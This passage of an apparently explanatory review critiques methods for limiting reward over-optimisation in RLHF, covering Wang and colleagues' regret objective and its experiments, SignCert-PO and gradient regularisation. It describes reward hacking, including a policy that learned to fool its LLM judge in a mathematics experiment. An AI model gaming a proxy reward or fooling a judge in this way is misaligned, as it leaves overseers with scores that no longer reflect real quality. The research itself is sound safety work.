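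| 0.6 and 0 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 1.2 |

Only the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ costs have this property (section 6). Under the other ℓp costs, the term depends on responses that the group may not contain.

Either norm would work, since ℓ∞ acts like ℓ1 with twice the radius. Wang and colleagues choose ℓ1 because its worst case changes the reward of only one response, while the ℓ∞ worst case changes the rewards of all of them.

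Other costs can still be used. For ℓ2, the squared dual norm is 1 − 2πᵢ + Σπⱼ², and the last term is the average probability of a response drawn from the policy, which one could estimate from a group of samples. The ℓ1 cost is simpler because it needs no such estimate.

### The main experiment

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, on the opening requests from a public collection of conversations with an assistant. The proxy was a reward model of about 184 million parameters, which they first fine-tuned on 20,000 response pairs labelled by the gold reward model. After fine-tuning, the proxy and gold models preferred the same response in 85.7% of 5,000 held-out pairs.

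Each run had 300 updates, with 16 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt, for about 77,000 responses per run. Every fifth update, the gold model scored new responses to held-out prompts. No run used a KL penalty. Results are gains over the initial policy, averaged over five random seeds.

| Method | Peak gold gain | Proxy gain at that point | KL divergence at that point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
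| Regret, smooth maximum, growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret, hard maximum | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an older method that trains a second model to estimate advantages. Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) assigns a low value to tokens that its training data do not support. InfoRM uses a reward model to penalise responses. This model compresses its input to discard irrelevant features.

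The full method leads GRPO by 0.16, or about 13%. This lead would be at least two standard errors only if the standard deviation across seeds were below about 0.13. Wang and colleagues plot the spread across seeds but do not test the difference.

The reported gap between the proxy and gold gains is 1.10 for the full method and 1.53 for GRPO. But the two reward models score on different scales, so subtracting one gain from the other has no clear meaning. Even by this measure, the full method is close to PPO, which has a gap of 1.15.

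The hard-maximum variant, which follows the theory most directly, did worse than GRPO. Wang and colleagues also compare four variants that combine a hard or smooth maximum with a fixed or growing budget. The smooth maximum and the growing budget each improved results, and using both worked best.

The growing budget of section 8 becomes very large in these runs. A coefficient of 10 and a KL divergence of 32.5 give a scaled budget of about 325, or 20 for each response in the group, while the total proxy gain at that point is 2.53. A radius calibrated to plausible errors in the proxy would surely be smaller, so the budget looks more like a tuned training parameter than an estimate of the proxy's error.

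### Whether the baselines had a fair test

All six of the other methods meant to limit over-optimisation, including the hard-maximum variant, did worse than GRPO with no correction. At least two of them should not have fallen far behind if well tuned, because the worst-case value method with a radius of zero is plain GRPO, and InfoRM without its penalty is ordinary training on the proxy. Their low scores therefore show that the chosen settings were poor for this problem, not that the methods cannot help.

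Wang and colleagues say that they gave both robust objectives, worst-case value and regret, the same budget information. However, the two objectives respond differently to the same radius, as the three-option example in section 6 showed, so comparing each at its own best radius would be more informative. The published result, 0.79 against 1.43, supports the narrower claim that worst-case value is too cautious at a radius that suits the regret method.

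The ensembles also differ in their reward models, with five members that started from small language encoders such as MiniLM and DistilBERT, while most of the other methods used the fine-tuned proxy. Averaging weaker models may well give a worse signal than using one better model. The variance penalty had a fixed weight of 1, which corresponds to β = 0.5 in the effective reward of Hahami and colleagues. Testing an ensemble of copies of the main proxy, trained with different seeds, would have isolated the effect of pessimism.

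The regret method was tuned more than the baselines. Wang and colleagues tried 20 combinations of coefficient and temperature (five by four) for the smooth version with a growing budget alone, and they describe no comparable search for the baselines. They also did not compare the method with GRPO with a KL penalty, one of the most common safeguards. They argue that such a penalty limits how far the policy can follow a flawed reward but does not correct the reward. That is a reason to look for a better method, but the experiment does not show that the regret bonus works better than the penalty.

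### Weaker and stronger proxies

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other proxies. The first, the small reward model before fine-tuning, agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of pairs. With this proxy, over-optimisation was stronger and the methods' gold scores differed more. The second, a reward model of about 435 million parameters, agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, and the methods performed similarly with it. The paper presents these runs as graphs, without a table of peak values.

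The pattern fits the theory, because hedging helps only when the proxy may rank responses wrongly. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method is most valuable when the proxy is informative but imperfect. The result also suggests using a better reward model instead, since a developer who can obtain a proxy as good as the larger one has little need for the correction. The larger model was already publicly available and needed no fine-tuning.

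### A gold model in place of people

The gold model is itself a reward model trained on human preferences. It has the same architecture as the 435-million-parameter proxy, whereas the gold model in Gao et al. (section 1) had 6 billion parameters. A policy can score well by exploiting errors that a small evaluator shares with the proxy, and the resulting responses would count as improvements in this experiment.

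The gold model was also used for more than the final evaluation. It labelled the proxy's fine-tuning data, and Wang and colleagues propose using it to set the base budget and tune the remaining settings, but it never supplied rewards for the policy updates. Using it for labels is reasonable in a simulation, where it stands in for human raters. But tuning on gold scores assumes that a developer can get reliable judgements of every trial policy, and picking each method's peak requires such judgements throughout training.

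The limit of 128 tokens per response makes the test easier in one respect, because reward models often favour longer answers and a policy that cannot write them has less room to exploit this. Longer responses would also vary even more in total probability, which would shrink the smooth bonus further.

The implementation also differs from the theory. A scaled budget of 40 for 16 responses corresponds to a radius of 2.5 per possible response, or 2.5n in total. Suppose one response is good and all the other 10⁶⁴⁰ score less than 2.5 below it. The water-filling policy would then be almost uniform over these strings, most of them nonsense. The trained policies did not behave like this because the implementation works with shares of the group's probability.

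Wang and colleagues justify the rescaling by assuming that each sampled response has a probability near 1/n, but a language model's samples are far more likely than that. Even if each token had a probability of only one half, a 128-token response would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, compared with 10⁻⁶⁴⁰ under a uniform policy. The guarantees of section 6 therefore do not apply to the trained model, and the support for the method comes from its experimental results.

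As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication or a test of the method on a larger policy.

### Advantages that could change sign

The closest alternative perturbs the reward model itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that the sign of an advantage decides whether training makes a response more or less likely. A small reward error can therefore do serious damage if it reverses that sign.

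Many reward models compute a list of features h for each response and score it as ⟨w, h⟩ plus a constant, where w is a vector of learned weights. Ono and colleagues use a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage of response k is

Aₖ = ⟨w, hₖ − h̄⟩

where h̄ is the average feature vector of the group. If w can change by an ℓ2 length of at most ε, the dual-norm argument of section 3 shows that Aₖ can change by at most ε‖hₖ − h̄‖₂. The smallest change in w that brings the advantage to zero is therefore

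Δₖ = |Aₖ| / ‖hₖ − h̄‖₂

Their method, SignCert-PO, replaces each advantage with its worst case, (1 − ε/Δₖ)Aₖ.

If the three options in the example are treated as a group, their advantages are 0.33, 0.13 and −0.47. If each feature vector is at distance 1 from the average and ε = 0.2, the advantages become 0.13, −0.07 and −0.27. B's advantage changes sign because Ono and colleagues let the multiplier go below zero, so training now makes B less likely. They set ε in each batch to a chosen quantile of the values of Δ, so the radius does not have to be specified in units of reward.

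The paper's set of possible weights has the same effect as a Wasserstein ball around a point mass on w because the advantage is linear in w, though the paper does not use Wasserstein distances. However, the method chooses the worst-case weights separately for each response, as with the effective reward of section 2. It never uses response probabilities, so it avoids the numerical problem of the regret bonus. But it only allows for errors in the final weights, so if the features miss something that matters to people, such as whether a claim is true, no change in w can represent the error.

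Ono and colleagues tested SignCert-PO on summarisation and instruction following, with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. Their baselines included an ensemble with a variance penalty, BSPO, and AdvPO, a 2024 method that optimises against a pessimistic reward within a confidence region. In most settings, SignCert-PO's responses won the most comparisons under a gold reward model. These results are win rates on different tasks, so they cannot be compared with the gain of 1.43, and neither paper reports tests of the other's method.

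### Flat optima and better reward models

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat a large difference in proxy reward between two nearly identical responses as a sign that the proxy is probably wrong about at least one of them. Their method steers training away from regions where the proxy reward changes this sharply by subtracting a multiple of the squared gradient of expected reward from the objective.

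If the true reward changes smoothly, sharp differences in the proxy reward between similar responses provably imply errors. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses differ by at most 0.5 and their proxy rewards differ by more than 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the true probability that the response with the higher proxy reward is preferred is at most 62%, while the proxy implies at least 88%. The proxy's excess loss on comparisons is then at least 2 × (0.88 − 0.62)², or about 0.13, times the share of such pairs among the policy's responses.

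In one experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy solved school mathematics problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model judged the answers. During ordinary training, the gradient rose sharply as the policy learned to fool the judge, and the true score collapsed. A gradient penalty prevented this. In separate tests on human preferences, with policies of up to 3 billion parameters and GPT-4.1-Nano as judge, Ackermann and colleagues report higher win rates with the gradient penalty than with a KL penalty. These tests are larger than Wang and colleagues' test and include the safeguard it lacked, but they use a different judge, so the results cannot be compared directly.

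The paper acknowledges limits to the link between flatness and accuracy. The proof assumes continuous actions and normally distributed policies, but language models have neither. The method also does not detect flat errors. If a reward model overrates every confident answer by the same amount, small changes among confident answers do not reveal the error.

Other work improves the reward signal instead of hedging against its errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) notes that GRPO standardises rewards as if all were equally reliable. Its reward model estimates its own uncertainty, and the paper reports less reward hacking across three preference datasets. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) makes small updates to the reward model during training, using feedback from the current policy. In terms of the ball, this moves the centre as the policy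 changes, whereas a growing budget enlarges the radius around a fixed centre.

Researchers have also trained larger language models with distributionally robust methods, but using the balls around data described in section 2. Mandal and colleagues trained models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, and Xu and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion. Neither group measured how far a policy can optimise a fixed proxy before the gold score falls, so their results cannot confirm or contradict those of Wang and colleagues.
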